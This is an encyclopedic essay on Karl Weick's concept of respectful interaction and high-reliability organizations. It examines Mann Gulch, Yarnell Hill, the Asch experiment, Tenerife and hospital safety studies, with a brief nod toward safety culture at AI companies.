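# Weick's respectful interaction (trust, honesty and self-respect) and safety culture at AI companies

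## The Mann Gulch fire and how Weick explained it

In organizational psychology, respectful interaction is the way members of a group treat their own and one another's reports when they have to work out together what is happening. Karl Weick set out its three conditions, trust, honesty and self-respect, in a 1993 paper about a Montana forest fire that killed thirteen men. Safety researchers have since applied Weick's ideas to many kinds of hazardous work, and some writers now apply them to companies that build advanced AI, where an engineer may see a danger that the managers do not. How far the ideas can be relied on there depends partly on whether Weick explained the fire correctly.

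Weick, who died in May 2026 at 89, was a professor of organizational behavior and psychology and spent most of his career at the University of Michigan. In an obituary for the Academy of Management, Butcher (2026) quotes a colleague who remembered the night Weick's book club discussed *Young Men and Fire*, Norman Maclean's 1992 book on the Mann Gulch fire. Weick lectured on the book in April 1993 and turned the lecture into an article, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993), in which he asks why organizations unravel and how people can make them more resilient.

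### The fire

Mann Gulch is a steep side valley of the Missouri River. Lightning probably set a dead tree alight there on 4 August 1949. The next day was windy and 97°F. At 2:30 p.m. sixteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to remote fires, took off from Missoula. One fell sick in the turbulence and stayed on the plane. The other fifteen had jumped by about 4:10, from 2,000 feet instead of the usual 1,200. Their radio's parachute failed to open, and the radio smashed on the ground. Jim Harrison, a forest guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours, joined them.

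The fire was then burning along the ridge on the south side. Wagner Dodge, the foreman, scouted it with Harrison and came back worried that the thick forest near the landing place might be a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the men across to the north side and down toward the river, where they could attack the fire from behind. Dodge and Harrison ate a quick meal and caught up with the men at about 5:40.

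*Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) is the most detailed source for what came next. It is a reconstruction by a Forest Service fire scientist who had helped Maclean with his book, and it combines the survivors' memories and measured distances with mathematical models of how fire spreads. At about 5:45 Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning some 200 yards ahead, between the crew and the river. He turned the men around and led them back up the gulch, slanting uphill. This took them out of the timber and into dry grass, where fire moves much faster. The fire had been covering about 120 feet a minute among the trees, and by the end it was covering between 360 and 610 in the open. The crew averaged 170 feet a minute on the first leg of the retreat and about 360 on the last.

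At about 5:53, with the flames 75 to 100 yards behind, Dodge ordered the men to drop their heavy tools. Two minutes later he stopped and lit the grass in front of him. He wanted to burn off a patch so that the main fire would have no fuel when it reached that spot. He called to the men to lie down in the ashes with him, but nobody did. Someone, apparently Hellman, answered "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here". The main fire was about 50 yards away, and Rothermel estimated that it could cover that distance in 15 to 30 seconds.

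Dodge lay in the ashes while the fire went over him. In the first-person account that Wildfire Today reprints, three gusts of hot air almost lifted him off the ground, and by 6:10 he was standing and unburned. Two of the crew, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, reached the top and got through a crevice in the rock. The other twelve smokejumpers and Harrison died. Most of them died within minutes, and Hellman died at noon the next day. It took 450 men five more days to bring the fire under control.

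The official time of the deaths, 5:56 p.m., comes from the melted hands of Harrison's watch, but Weick repeats Maclean's doubts about it. A member of the Forest Service inquiry was in charge of seven or eight of the victims' watches, and the Service released only Harrison's. Another recovered watch read 5:42, and the testimony of Robert Jansson, a ranger who was near the river, pointed to a time closer to 5:30. In 1951 the same member of the inquiry persuaded Jansson, Sallee and Rumsey to change their accounts of the timing. Rothermel's figures cannot settle the question, because he used Harrison's watch to place the last few minutes, and he warns that his whole sequence consists of "reconstructed estimates". Only the intervals between events matter for Weick's argument, and these are based on distances and speeds as well as on the watch.

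### Weick's explanation

Sensemaking is the process by which people build a workable account of what is happening while they act on it. Weick contrasts it with decision making, which presupposes that people already know what question they face. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) repeats a definition he had published with colleagues in 2005: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". A plausible account can be good enough to keep a group moving and still be false. Later writers often speak of situational awareness instead, but that term refers to an accurate grasp of one's surroundings and of how they will develop, a result that sensemaking may or may not produce. Studying sensemaking means looking at who told whom what, and what the listener did with it.

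In Weick's account, a crew also needs a role structure, the set of positions and routines from which people know what to do and whom to follow. Dodge's crew had three positions. The leader sized up the fire, chose the route and gave the orders. The second in command walked at the rear, repeated the orders and checked that the men understood them. The rest dug the fire line.

Weick thinks the crew went through what he calls a cosmology episode, in which the world suddenly stops seeming orderly and people lose both their understanding of what is happening and their means of regaining it at the same time. He describes it as the reverse of déjà vu, in that everything seems strange and people don't know where they are or who to turn to.

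Weick's explanation starts with the smokejumpers' belief that they had jumped on what they called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten the next morning. According to Weick, they kept believing this despite growing evidence against it, partly because they took cues from one another. Dodge, the foreman, had stopped for supper, and a crewman named David Navon was taking photographs, which made the fire seem less serious. Then Dodge turned them away from the river, where they had expected to be safe, and most of them had not seen what he had seen.

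Meanwhile the crew's roles were breaking down. With Hellman in front, nobody at the back repeated the orders, and he was choosing the route although he was more used to passing on instructions than giving them. The line stretched out, and Navon tried to take the lead. Weick argues that the order to drop tools weakened the roles further, because a firefighter running from a fire without his tools has little reason left to think of himself as a firefighter or to obey a fire foreman. When Dodge lit his match, the men thought he had "gone nuts".

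The paper's central theoretical idea is that these two losses can reinforce each other. Ordinarily, agreeing on what is happening helps people settle who does what, and knowing their roles helps them agree on what is happening. But when role structure weakens, people share less understanding, which weakens the structure further, and nothing inside this loop stops it. Drawing on Freud's remarks on armies, Weick adds that panic results from a group's break-up rather than causing it, because a man who has lost his ties to the others faces the danger alone, and it seems greater to him. A group can escape the loop if one loss prompts people to repair the other, for instance if people who no longer understand their situation turn to each other and re-establish who is doing what.

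Weick proposes four sources of resilience that would help a group do this:

- Improvisation: people who are used to making do with whatever is at hand can invent a new order when the old one fails, as Dodge did with his fire.
- Virtual role systems: each member carries the whole crew in his head and can take over any role that falls vacant.
- The attitude of wisdom: people use what they know while doubting that it is complete.
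- Respectful interaction: people meet the three conditions in dealing with each other from moment to moment, which is easier with even one partner.

Wildland firefighters put the third item into practice with a protocol, dating from 1991 or earlier, that calls for lookouts, communication, escape routes and safety zones. In his 2020 essay, Weick interprets lookouts and communication as ways of acting on what the crew believes about the fire, and escape routes and safety zones as ways of acting on the possibility that the crew is wrong.

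### Did Weick get the fire right?

Weick's only source was Maclean's book. It was a good source, although how Weick used it is open to doubt. Maclean had taken both surviving crewmen back to the gulch, searched the archives and walked the slopes in summer heat. Weick calculated that these methods guarded against 12 of 15 standard sources of error.

Weick's most persistent critic is Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at the Copenhagen Business School who writes the blog "Research as a Second Language". He announced a conference talk on the subject in a 2009 post there, *hang on to your tools*, and later made the full argument in a book chapter, *Multiple Failures of Scholarship* (Basbøll, 2010). He checks Weick's claims against the pages of Maclean that Weick cites.

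Maclean's account, which is Weick's only source, supports Basbøll on the question of panic. Maclean reports that the survivors denied any panic, and comments that "something like that is probably true". He does describe the men as "free to disintegrate and free to finally be afraid", which sounds like Weick and Freud, but he places that moment after they had run past Dodge and his fire. If the group lost its structure and the men lost their nerve only after refusing the escape fire, that collapse cannot explain the refusal.

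The 10:00 fire is less clear-cut. In a later post, *Error and Blame, part 1*, Basbøll (2015) notes that smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a 10:00 fire, so the phrase expressed an attitude and a Forest Service policy more than a judgment about this fire. He adds that the crew gave up hope of finishing by morning after about an hour on the ground, and that the terrain hid the fire at the worst moment. These points weaken Weick's claim of "stubborn belief". But the crew could have given up the timetable without seeing danger. Sallee told the official inquiry that he had looked at the fire and "decided it wasn't bad", and Rothermel reports that both survivors said the crew was not worried about safety when Dodge rejoined them at 5:40. So the crew probably did underestimate the fire until very late, but there is little evidence that they ignored warnings in order to keep doing so.

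Basbøll is angriest about blame. Weick wrote of "multiple failures of leadership" and faulted Dodge for not building his team beforehand, and some later management writers turned this into "Dodge's failure". Weick was more careful, allowing that poor training or the culture of the time might be at fault, and that even the best leaders can suffer when structures break down. But he left out Maclean's point that the Forest Service could not afford to keep crews together in camp. It sent its men out on menial jobs and made up each crew from the names at the top of a list, which is why Dodge led near-strangers. Basbøll is surely right that a paper about organizations should have discussed this.

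He goes too far in the other direction when he says that no amount of resilience or organizing could have saved the men. Dodge lived, and the official board of review concluded that the others would have lived too if they had gone into the burned patch with him. The patch was small, so perhaps not all of them would have survived. Still, for a few seconds, following Dodge's order could have saved lives, and Weick's question about what would have made the men follow it is fair. Lack of time may explain much of why they did not.

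Some of Weick's defenders say that he was never making factual claims and only wanted to get people thinking. Basbøll replies that the stories make people think because people believe them. The story has also kept changing. The colleague Butcher quotes recalled that only those who dropped their tools survived. But the official report placed all the tools within a circle 100 feet across, which suggests that the whole crew dropped them together. Weick's 2020 essay comes closest to a softer view of blame. Writing about a friendly-fire incident over Iraq, he approvingly quotes the idea that such tragedies involve "good people struggling to make sense" rather than bad people making bad decisions.

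### Yarnell Hill

Strangers and loose roles may have been the trouble at Mann Gulch, but a wildfire has also killed a close-knit crew. On 30 June 2013 a fire at Yarnell Hill in Arizona killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, who were fully staffed, up to date in their training and used to working together. Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) compare the two disasters in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*. The hotshots had been safe on ground that had already burned. They left it for a ranch they also considered safe, and a ridge hid the fire that caught them on the way.

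The proposed explanation is a "trigger trap", in which fast-changing conditions, including weather the fire itself creates, keep making people restart their assessment, so they never reach a settled understanding. The evidence is mixed. Forecasters warned of strong winds at 2:02 p.m. and again at 3:26. Parrish and colleagues suggest the crew may have discounted the second warning because the first came to nothing. But a crew that discounts a warning has stopped reassessing, which is nearly the opposite of being stuck in reassessment. The study also uses only published reports, and the men who chose the route left no account of why. A stronger test would compare crews that died with crews that survived, such as the 73 firefighters who escaped injury after a fire trapped them in 1985, a case Rothermel describes.

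The case does show that good training and strong ties within a team are not enough. At Yarnell Hill, communication broke down between the team and everyone else. During the last half hour, the commanders could not confirm where the hotshots were, and a tanker aircraft carrying 11,400 gallons of retardant circled nearby, its crew unsure whether the men below needed help. Parrish and colleagues repeat the investigators' suggestion that the hotshots may not have reported their move over the radio because they did not want to give busy commanders one more detail to handle.

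## What trust, honesty and self-respect require

If the Granite Mountain Hotshots did stay off the radio out of consideration for busy commanders, the commanders missed a fact they badly needed. Respectful interaction concerns choices like this. Weick took its three conditions from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had drawn them from a famous experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines.

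### Asch's experiment

Solomon Asch (1955), a psychologist at Swarthmore College, described the experiment in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two large cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three, one the same length as the single line and the others different by at least three quarters of an inch. The students took turns saying aloud which line matched. All but one were working with Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before he spoke.

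People who match such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter never did, and a few almost always did. The result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, found an error rate of 33%, and cited an average of 25% across 44 earlier replications.

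Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but adding more made little difference. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% when that person chose a line further off than the majority's.

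Subjects also made more errors after losing a partner. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subjects began to yield about as often as people who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

### Campbell's three rules

Campbell's 1990 chapter on these results, "Asch's moral epistemology for socially shared knowledge", treats the experiment as a problem about what people owe one another as sources of knowledge. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people's reports, so a subject has some reason to doubt himself when seven people with normal eyesight contradict him. But if he just repeats what they said, the group learns nothing from him.

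Weick adapts three rules from the chapter:

- Trust: respect other people's reports, and be willing to base beliefs and actions on them.
- Honesty: report what you observe, so that others can use it to reach valid beliefs.
- Self-respect: respect your own perceptions, and combine them with other people's reports without belittling either.

The rules separate what a person believes from what he reports. A subject may conclude that the majority is probably right and still owe the group his own observation. Some of Asch's subjects came to think that the majority was correct but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to say what they saw.

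According to Weick, respectful interaction depends on intersubjectivity, a shared understanding that two or more people form by exchanging and combining their own readings of a situation. He takes the idea from the sociologist Norbert Wiley, who adds that the exchange changes the people involved, leaving each with a view that is partly the other's. Agreement alone is not enough, as Asch's experiment shows. The majority all agreed, but they were following instructions, and the subject could not ask them why they had chosen that line. Weick thinks that when events move fast, only people talking face to face can keep up, because formal roles change too slowly, so he takes his examples from airline cockpits.

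### The cockpit at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff in mist at Tenerife without clearance and hit a Pan Am 747 that was still taxiing on the runway. The collision killed 583 people. Weick writes that the KLM copilot had a strong hunch that the Pan Am aircraft was in front of them, but "said nothing" about it or about the illegal departure.

The copilot did object once, when engine power first rose slightly. The accident summary *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* quotes him telling the captain, "wait a minute, we don't have an ATC [air traffic control] clearance". The captain said he knew that and told him to ask for it. The controllers replied with a departure clearance, which sets the route after takeoff but does not permit the takeoff.

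Then the captain opened the throttles. According to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*, the flustered copilot radioed "We are now at takeoff", and the tower thought he meant the plane was waiting in position. The flight engineer twice asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear, but the captain kept going. The Spanish investigators' report, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), lists his reply to the engineer as part of the fundamental cause of the accident.

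So Weick's account needs correcting. He is right that the copilot did not openly challenge the captain once the aircraft was rolling, but the copilot had challenged him shortly before, and the engineer raised the danger that killed them. The crew expressed their doubts in an unclear radio message and a question, and the captain did not act on them.

### The conditions one at a time

Trust in Campbell's sense applies to a report, whatever the rank of the person who makes it. A captain and his flight engineer owe it to each other equally, which is one way it differs from obedience. It also lets people judge whom to believe. In his last essay, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997), Campbell described the trust that scientists place in each other as "great (albeit selective)". Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*,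 reviews experiments in which even children trusted selectively. They preferred informants who had been reliable before, but switched to a less reliable one who was better placed to see.

Relying on others makes most sense when one can't judge well alone. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which two other people gave wrong answers about what everyone had just been shown. Offering subjects money for accuracy made them follow the others less when the task was easy and more when it was hard. The study had only 90 participants, but the pattern makes sense for people who want to be right.

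Weick slightly blurs the distinction between trust and obedience when he lists "trusting compliance" among what respectful interaction makes possible. At Mann Gulch the two would have looked the same, because the men had only seconds to decide whether to believe Dodge about the burned patch. When people have more time, they can trust a report and still question it. If people have honesty and self-respect but don't trust each other, they say clearly what they have seen and nobody acts on it.

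Honesty requires putting an observation in a form the listener can use, but it doesn't require bluntness. The engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, which left the captain to work out that the engineer thought it might not be. It would have been polite to say, "Captain, Pan Am has not reported clear of the runway."

Linguists call this softening mitigated speech. The speaker, usually a subordinate, turns a warning or request into a hint or a question. Weick quotes a 1990 book by David O'Hare and Stanley Roscoe on linguists who studied the cockpit conversations at Tenerife and on Air Florida flight 90, which crashed in Washington in 1982. Both copilots softened their requests and suggestions. The linguists found that subordinates did this much more often than captains, and that other crew members were less likely to follow up a topic raised in softened form. O'Hare and Roscoe concluded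 that crews should train in unmitigated speech. The linguists' finding is a correlation, though. People may also hedge more when they are less sure, and then a captain has some reason to give a hedged remark less weight. But a captain who hears only the hedge cannot tell whether the speaker is unsure or being deferential. When only honesty is missing, the observer is confident of what he saw and the listeners would have believed him, but he does not tell them plainly.

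Self-respect differs from stubbornness, though the two are easy to confuse. A stubborn person keeps his view by dismissing everyone else's, which Campbell's third rule forbids. Asch noticed that his independent subjects did respond to the majority, but had "a capacity to recover from doubt" that set them apart. Self-respect also differs from thinking well of oneself in general. Franzen and Mader measured their subjects' self-esteem and found no convincing link with how often they conformed.

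People who lack only self-respect may still be sincere. Some of Asch's subjects quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", and then said what they believed. The group still lost an observation, and nobody listening could have known.

Trust, honesty and self-respect all differ from psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate members for speaking up or admitting error. That belief is about consequences, and it bears mostly on honesty. Some of Asch's subjects thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide, and feeling safer might have helped them. It would have done less for those who had concluded that they were wrong. A crew can feel safe with a captain who listens pleasantly and then ignores them. And some people report honestly without feeling safe, like the subject whom Asch photographed looking strained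 as he disagreed with the majority on all 12 trials.

### What the conditions add, in numbers

A made-up example shows how much a group can gain. Suppose three lookouts must each judge whether a fire has crossed a ridge. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one lookout's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. They report honestly and go with the majority. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a single lookout.

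The group loses this whole gain if any one condition fails. If two lookouts doubt themselves and copy the first, the group has three votes but only one observation, and it is right 70% of the time. It does no better if two of them stay silent, or if they speak and whoever decides disbelieves them both. Many of Asch's subjects suspected that the majority were copying too, like "sheep" following whoever had answered first. If so, the seven answers were no better evidence than one, but these subjects went along with them anyway.

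The gain also depends on the lookouts' errors being independent. Suppose that a misleading cue, such as smoke lying along the ridge, fools all three lookouts in 20% of cases, and that they do as well as before in the other 80%. A single lookout is then right in 0.8 × 70% = 56% of cases, and the majority in 0.8 × 78.4% = 62.7%. Talking still helps, but when the smoke fools everyone, the group is wrong however well its members treat each other. A crew whose view is blocked, as at Mann Gulch and Yarnell Hill, needs a report from someone at another location.

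Majority voting is also cruder than what Campbell had in mind, because it counts every report equally. People who combine reports can give more weight to whoever could see best.

### Is a partner worth more than an organization?

Weick suggests that "perhaps it's more important that you have a partner than an organization" when fighting fires. He argues that a partner brings a second set of ideas and observations and makes it easier to hold out against a majority. He points out that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together and lived. After Rumsey squeezed through the crevice, he fell, half hysterical, into a juniper bush that would soon have burned. Sallee stopped and looked at him coldly, without a word, until he got up, and they ran on together.

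Sallee probably saved Rumsey's life, but Mann Gulch is poor evidence for the general claim. Dodge, the foreman, survived alone. There were only three survivors to compare, and Weick does not consider whether any of the dead had also been running in pairs. Having a partner also did not help Sallee and Rumsey understand the purpose of Dodge's escape fire.

Asch's results better support part of the claim. A single ally helped people resist a mistaken majority, even when the ally's own answer was wrong. But if the ally then joined the majority, the subject was about as likely to conform as if he had been alone from the start. The experiment also didn't involve an organization, so it can't show that a partner matters more than the organization does. At Tenerife, the copilot and the engineer both had doubts, which in principle made them partners, but their doubts didn't sway the captain. Partners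 still need someone with authority to listen, and that depends on how the organization works.

### Were Asch's subjects wrong to conform?

On a strict reading of Campbell's rules, every subject who saw the right line and named another broke the rule of honesty. The psychologists Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer challenged that kind of judgment in 2006. They pointed out that Asch's subjects contradicted a unanimous majority about two times in three, and that the typical subject dissented nine times and agreed three. Someone who always dissents can seem arrogant. They argued that a subject who agreed now and then could make his own view plain and also show the others that he took them seriously.

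Hodges and Geyer think that subjects were trying to balance truth, trust and social solidarity. In extracts from their paper quoted in Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*, they define solidarity as a commitment to integrate one's own views with others' "without deprecating either". This is very close to Campbell's third rule, and Hodges cites Campbell in support. The disagreement is therefore a narrow one, about whether a person can serve these values by giving an answer he believes is false.

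Hodges and Geyer are right that agreeing three times out of twelve does not make someone a coward. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, likewise objects that they usually describe a mixed result as plain conformity. But courtesy cannot explain all the yielding. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, more than four in ten subjects conformed on at least four of the twelve trials, and almost 11% on ten or more. Polite subjects would also have had reason to agree sometimes with a single opponent, but Asch found that subjects hardly ever did.

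The explanations Asch's subjects gave only partly fit the theory. Some said they had yielded so as not to spoil his results, which was a courtesy to him. Others thought they were wrong or wanted to hide a defect, and everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Hodges replies that the balancing is almost certainly not a conscious strategy. He may be right, but that makes the theory harder to check against interviews. A better test would be whether people agree more with strangers than with friends, as the theory predicts, because friends already trust each other and can be blunt. Theories that attribute conformity to the influence of a close group predict the opposite.

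Campbell's rule of honesty applies even when the motive is courtesy, because a listener cannot tell a polite false answer from a real observation. In Asch's classroom this did no harm, and when Franzen and Mader paid people for correct answers, their error rate fell from 33% to 25%, so some of them may have been agreeing because a wrong answer had no consequences. In a cockpit, a polite false answer could be dangerous. One of Asch's subjects managed to be both polite and honest. He dissented every time the others were wrong, but he said "Three, sir" when he disagreed and dropped the "sir" when everyone gave the right answer. Hodges and Geyer interpret the "sir" as a signal to the other students that his duty to the experimenter left him no choice. He was courteous without changing what he reported, whereas mitigated speech softens the report itself, so the listener may miss the warning.

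### How leaders prepare a crew

Airline crews are often near-strangers, as Dodge's men were, so they cannot count on habits built over years together. Weick thinks the captain has the best chance to influence how crew members treat each other before anything goes wrong. He relies on Robert Ginnett's 1993 study of captains whom check airmen (pilots who assess other pilots) had identified as excellent team leaders.

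These captains put more into building the team when it first met. They briefed the crew on the task, who belonged to the team, how they expected people to behave and how authority would work, and they spent the most time on whatever airline procedure had not already settled. They counted flight attendants, gate staff and air traffic controllers as part of the crew, while weaker captains counted only the people in the cockpit. Crew members learned that the others expected them to both listen and speak. One captain told his crew that the airline assigned the seats in the cockpit by seniority rather than competence, and that he would be glad to hear about anything they noticed. Weick points out that this captain was telling the crew that anyone, including him, could make a mistake, not that he was incompetent.

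The excellent captains also kept their authority. Their calm, technical briefings showed they had thought about the flight, and they moved between giving orders and inviting discussion. Their briefings were no longer than other captains', but they talked less and listened more.

Ginnett's comparison, as Weick reports it, relies on check airmen's opinions of which captains led well. They may have admired some captains partly for how they handled a crew, and Weick gives no figures on whether those crews caught more errors. Campbell's last essay suggests another reason for caution. He believed in preaching honesty to scientists but thought incentives did more. He thought experimental physicists were unusually honest about their work because rivals repeat important experiments and the field punishes cheats severely. If the same is true of flight crews, how a captain reacts when a junior officer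 first corrects him will matter more than anything he says in the briefing.

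## High-reliability research and its use in writing on AI companies

In the 1980s, another group of researchers began studying how whole organizations, rather than single crews, do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. Weick soon joined them. People writing about AI who use Weick's ideas have mostly taken them from this research.

### Aircraft carriers, power plants and five principles

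High-reliability research was partly a response to *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some technologies are so complex that catastrophic accidents are bound to happen. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their students then studied organizations that seemed to be avoiding such accidents, including nuclear power plants, air traffic control, the electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, where many people write about AI safety, describes a nuclear carrier as both a power plant and an air traffic control center, crewed mostly by 20-year-olds without much training.

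Weick's early contribution was a 1987 article on culture. According to the summary in AHRQ's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), he argued that as technology grows more complex, the people running it need to match its complexity, which they can do by communicating better, delegating responsibility and telling each other stories about past errors. (AHRQ is the US government's agency for research on health care quality.) In 1999 he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published a paper on what they called collective mindfulness. Sutcliffe told AHRQ in an interview that until then the research had stayed in a niche, mostly among people who studied organizational crises. Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) brought it to managers in the form of five principles:

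- Preoccupation with failure: people stay wary of what could go wrong and study near misses.
- Reluctance to simplify: they question the accepted explanation and look for others.
- Sensitivity to operations: they keep track of what is happening now and who knows what.
- Commitment to resilience: they practise catching and containing errors before the damage grows.
- Deference to expertise: in a crisis, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

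The 1999 paper had a different fifth item, "under-specification of structures". In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) describes this as an arrangement in which anyone could raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of an anomaly spread through the whole organization instead of up a fixed reporting line. This gives a junior person with a warning more power than deference to expertise does, because he can stop the work before anyone agrees that he is the expert.

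### Where respectful interaction fits

Trust, honesty and self-respect describe how two people treat each other's reports, unlike the five principles, which describe what a group does. In the lecture *Safety Culture and High-Reliability*, Vogus (2014), a management researcher who often works with Sutcliffe, argues that hiring people partly for their interpersonal skills, and appraising them in ways that help them learn, encourages respectful interaction between pairs of colleagues. In this account, respectful interaction makes it easier for the group to follow the five principles, and following them makes patients safer.

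It makes sense that high-reliability practices depend on respectful interaction. A group can study its near misses only if the people involved report them honestly. Questioning the accepted explanation takes enough self-respect to hold on to a reading the others don't share. Deference to expertise requires a senior person to act on a junior person's report, which is trust in Campbell's sense.

*Managing the Unexpected* gives similar advice, but less systematically. According to the summary of the book reproduced in the LessWrong post, people who want to understand events below the surface "must trust and respect each other, even when they disagree". Experts should share what they know even when others don't want to hear it, and hand over authority when they reach the limits of their knowledge. Together these come close to Campbell's three conditions, but they are scattered among audit questions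 and tips on expertise, so a reader who remembers only the five headings will miss them. *Doing No Harm*, by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, later set out a broader framework for hospitals, in which leaders enable a safety culture, front-line staff enact it and learning practices elaborate it. Vogus's lecture lists making it safe to speak up as part of enabling, and voicing concerns as part of enacting.

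Respectful interaction is closely related to heedful interrelating, which Weick and Roberts described in a 1993 article about aircraft carrier flight decks. People interrelate heedfully when they each keep the joint operation in mind and fit their own work to it. A deckhand who gets a plane ready early without noticing that another aircraft still occupies the space it needs is not interrelating heedfully, even if he prepared the plane well. Heedful interrelating is about actions and respectful interaction is about reports. People need each other's reports to fit their actions together, because nobody on a flight deck can see the whole operation. Both failed at Tenerife, where the KLM captain dismissed his engineer's question and began a takeoff that did not fit what the tower and the Pan Am crew were doing.

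### The evidence from hospitals

The best quantitative evidence comes from a survey of nurses. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) turned the five principles into nine survey statements, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them". Between December 2003 and June 2004 they sent the survey to all 3,298 registered nurses in 13 Catholic hospitals belonging to one American health system. About half of them replied, giving responses from 1,685 nurses in 125 units. For 94 of the units, the researchers also counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff reported over the next six months.

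Units that scored higher reported fewer medication errors and fewer falls. After adjustment for patients per nurse, nurses' education and experience, type of unit and other differences, a unit scoring one point higher on the seven-point scale would be expected to report about 49% fewer medication errors (the coefficient is −0.678, and e<sup>−0.678</sup> is about 0.51), with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 60%. It would be expected to report 47% fewer falls.

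A full point is a big difference, though. In a second analysis, of 78 of the units, the standard deviation between units was only 0.35 points, and a gap of that size would correspond to about 21% fewer errors. The estimates also vary, with Vogus's 2014 lecture giving 35% fewer errors and 69% fewer falls per point. In the second analysis, the unadjusted correlation between safety organizing and reported errors was weak (−0.18) and not statistically significant.

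A more serious difficulty is that the researchers counted reported errors. In the second analysis, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) cite earlier work in which reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. Suppose one unit makes 100 errors and reports 5, while another makes 60 and reports 9. The second unit is safer but has the worse record. Vogus and Sutcliffe reply that nurse managers rated quality of care lower in units with more reported errors, which suggests that the reports partly track real errors. That helps, but the managers may have seen the same reports, which could have influenced their ratings.

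They found that units whose nurses trusted their manager more reported about 22% *more* medication errors per point of trust, other things being equal. Perhaps these nurses made more mistakes, but they may have been more willing to admit them. Where trust was high, units that did more safety organizing reported many fewer errors. Where trust was one standard deviation below average, the published coefficients imply no benefit from safety organizing (−0.29 + 0.68 × 0.75 = +0.22). So talking about errors may do little good when people doubt the person who has to act on what they say. But the survey measured only whether nurses thought their manager was fair and had integrity, not whether the manager believed what nurses reported, which is what Campbell meant by trust.

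Vogus also tried to measure respectful interaction, as trust, honesty and self-respect between pairs of nurses. In his 2014 lecture he reports a statistical model of 95 nursing units in which respectful interaction links management practices to the five principles, and so indirectly links those practices to patient safety. The model fitted the data moderately well, scoring 0.93 on an index where Vogus and Sutcliffe had earlier treated 0.95 as good. This is encouraging, but a questionnaire may be a poor way to detect a lack of self-respect, since people who yield to others, like Asch's subjects, may not realize how often they do it.

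All of this evidence is correlational. Nobody assigned some units to follow the five principles and others not to, and units with fewer emergencies may just have more time to talk. The analyses also draw on the same survey, so they aren't independent confirmations. Vogus told AHRQ that high-reliability methods are consistently associated with fewer errors and falls, but are no "magic cure-all".

### Luck, complexity and Perrow's objection

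Another weakness of the original studies is that the researchers chose organizations because they had succeeded. Suppose 100 organizations each run a 5% risk of catastrophe every year. After thirty years, about 21 will still have a clean record by luck alone (0.95<sup>30</sup> = 0.21). A researcher who studied only those 21 would surely find some habits they had in common, but the other 79 might have had the same habits.

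Luck is a less plausible explanation for carriers and air traffic control, which handle aircraft so often that a careless organization would soon have accidents. It is harder to rule out for a nuclear plant, where the worst accidents are very rare. The hospital studies partly answer the objection, because Vogus and Sutcliffe compared units with good and bad records. A before-and-after study would be better still. The LessWrong post describes one, in which a hospital group introduced high-reliability practices and reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The post's author found this hard to believe. An event counted as serious only if staff had departed from the standard of care, and the hospitals' own risk department decided which incidents to refer for investigation. The post also mentions no comparison group.

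Perrow's objection would apply even if the studies had no flaws. He thought that when a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than people can stop it, accidents will eventually happen however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and possible interactions. Weick and Sutcliffe accept some of this, and in their book they tell managers that mindfulness matters most where processes are complex and tightly linked. They disagree with Perrow about how much mindfulness can achieve.

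In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks added controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is best, and reduces both risk and complexity. This is a good reply to Perrow where engineers can build such a model. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's method will work for AI systems, whose behavior comes from training examples rather than step-by-step instructions.

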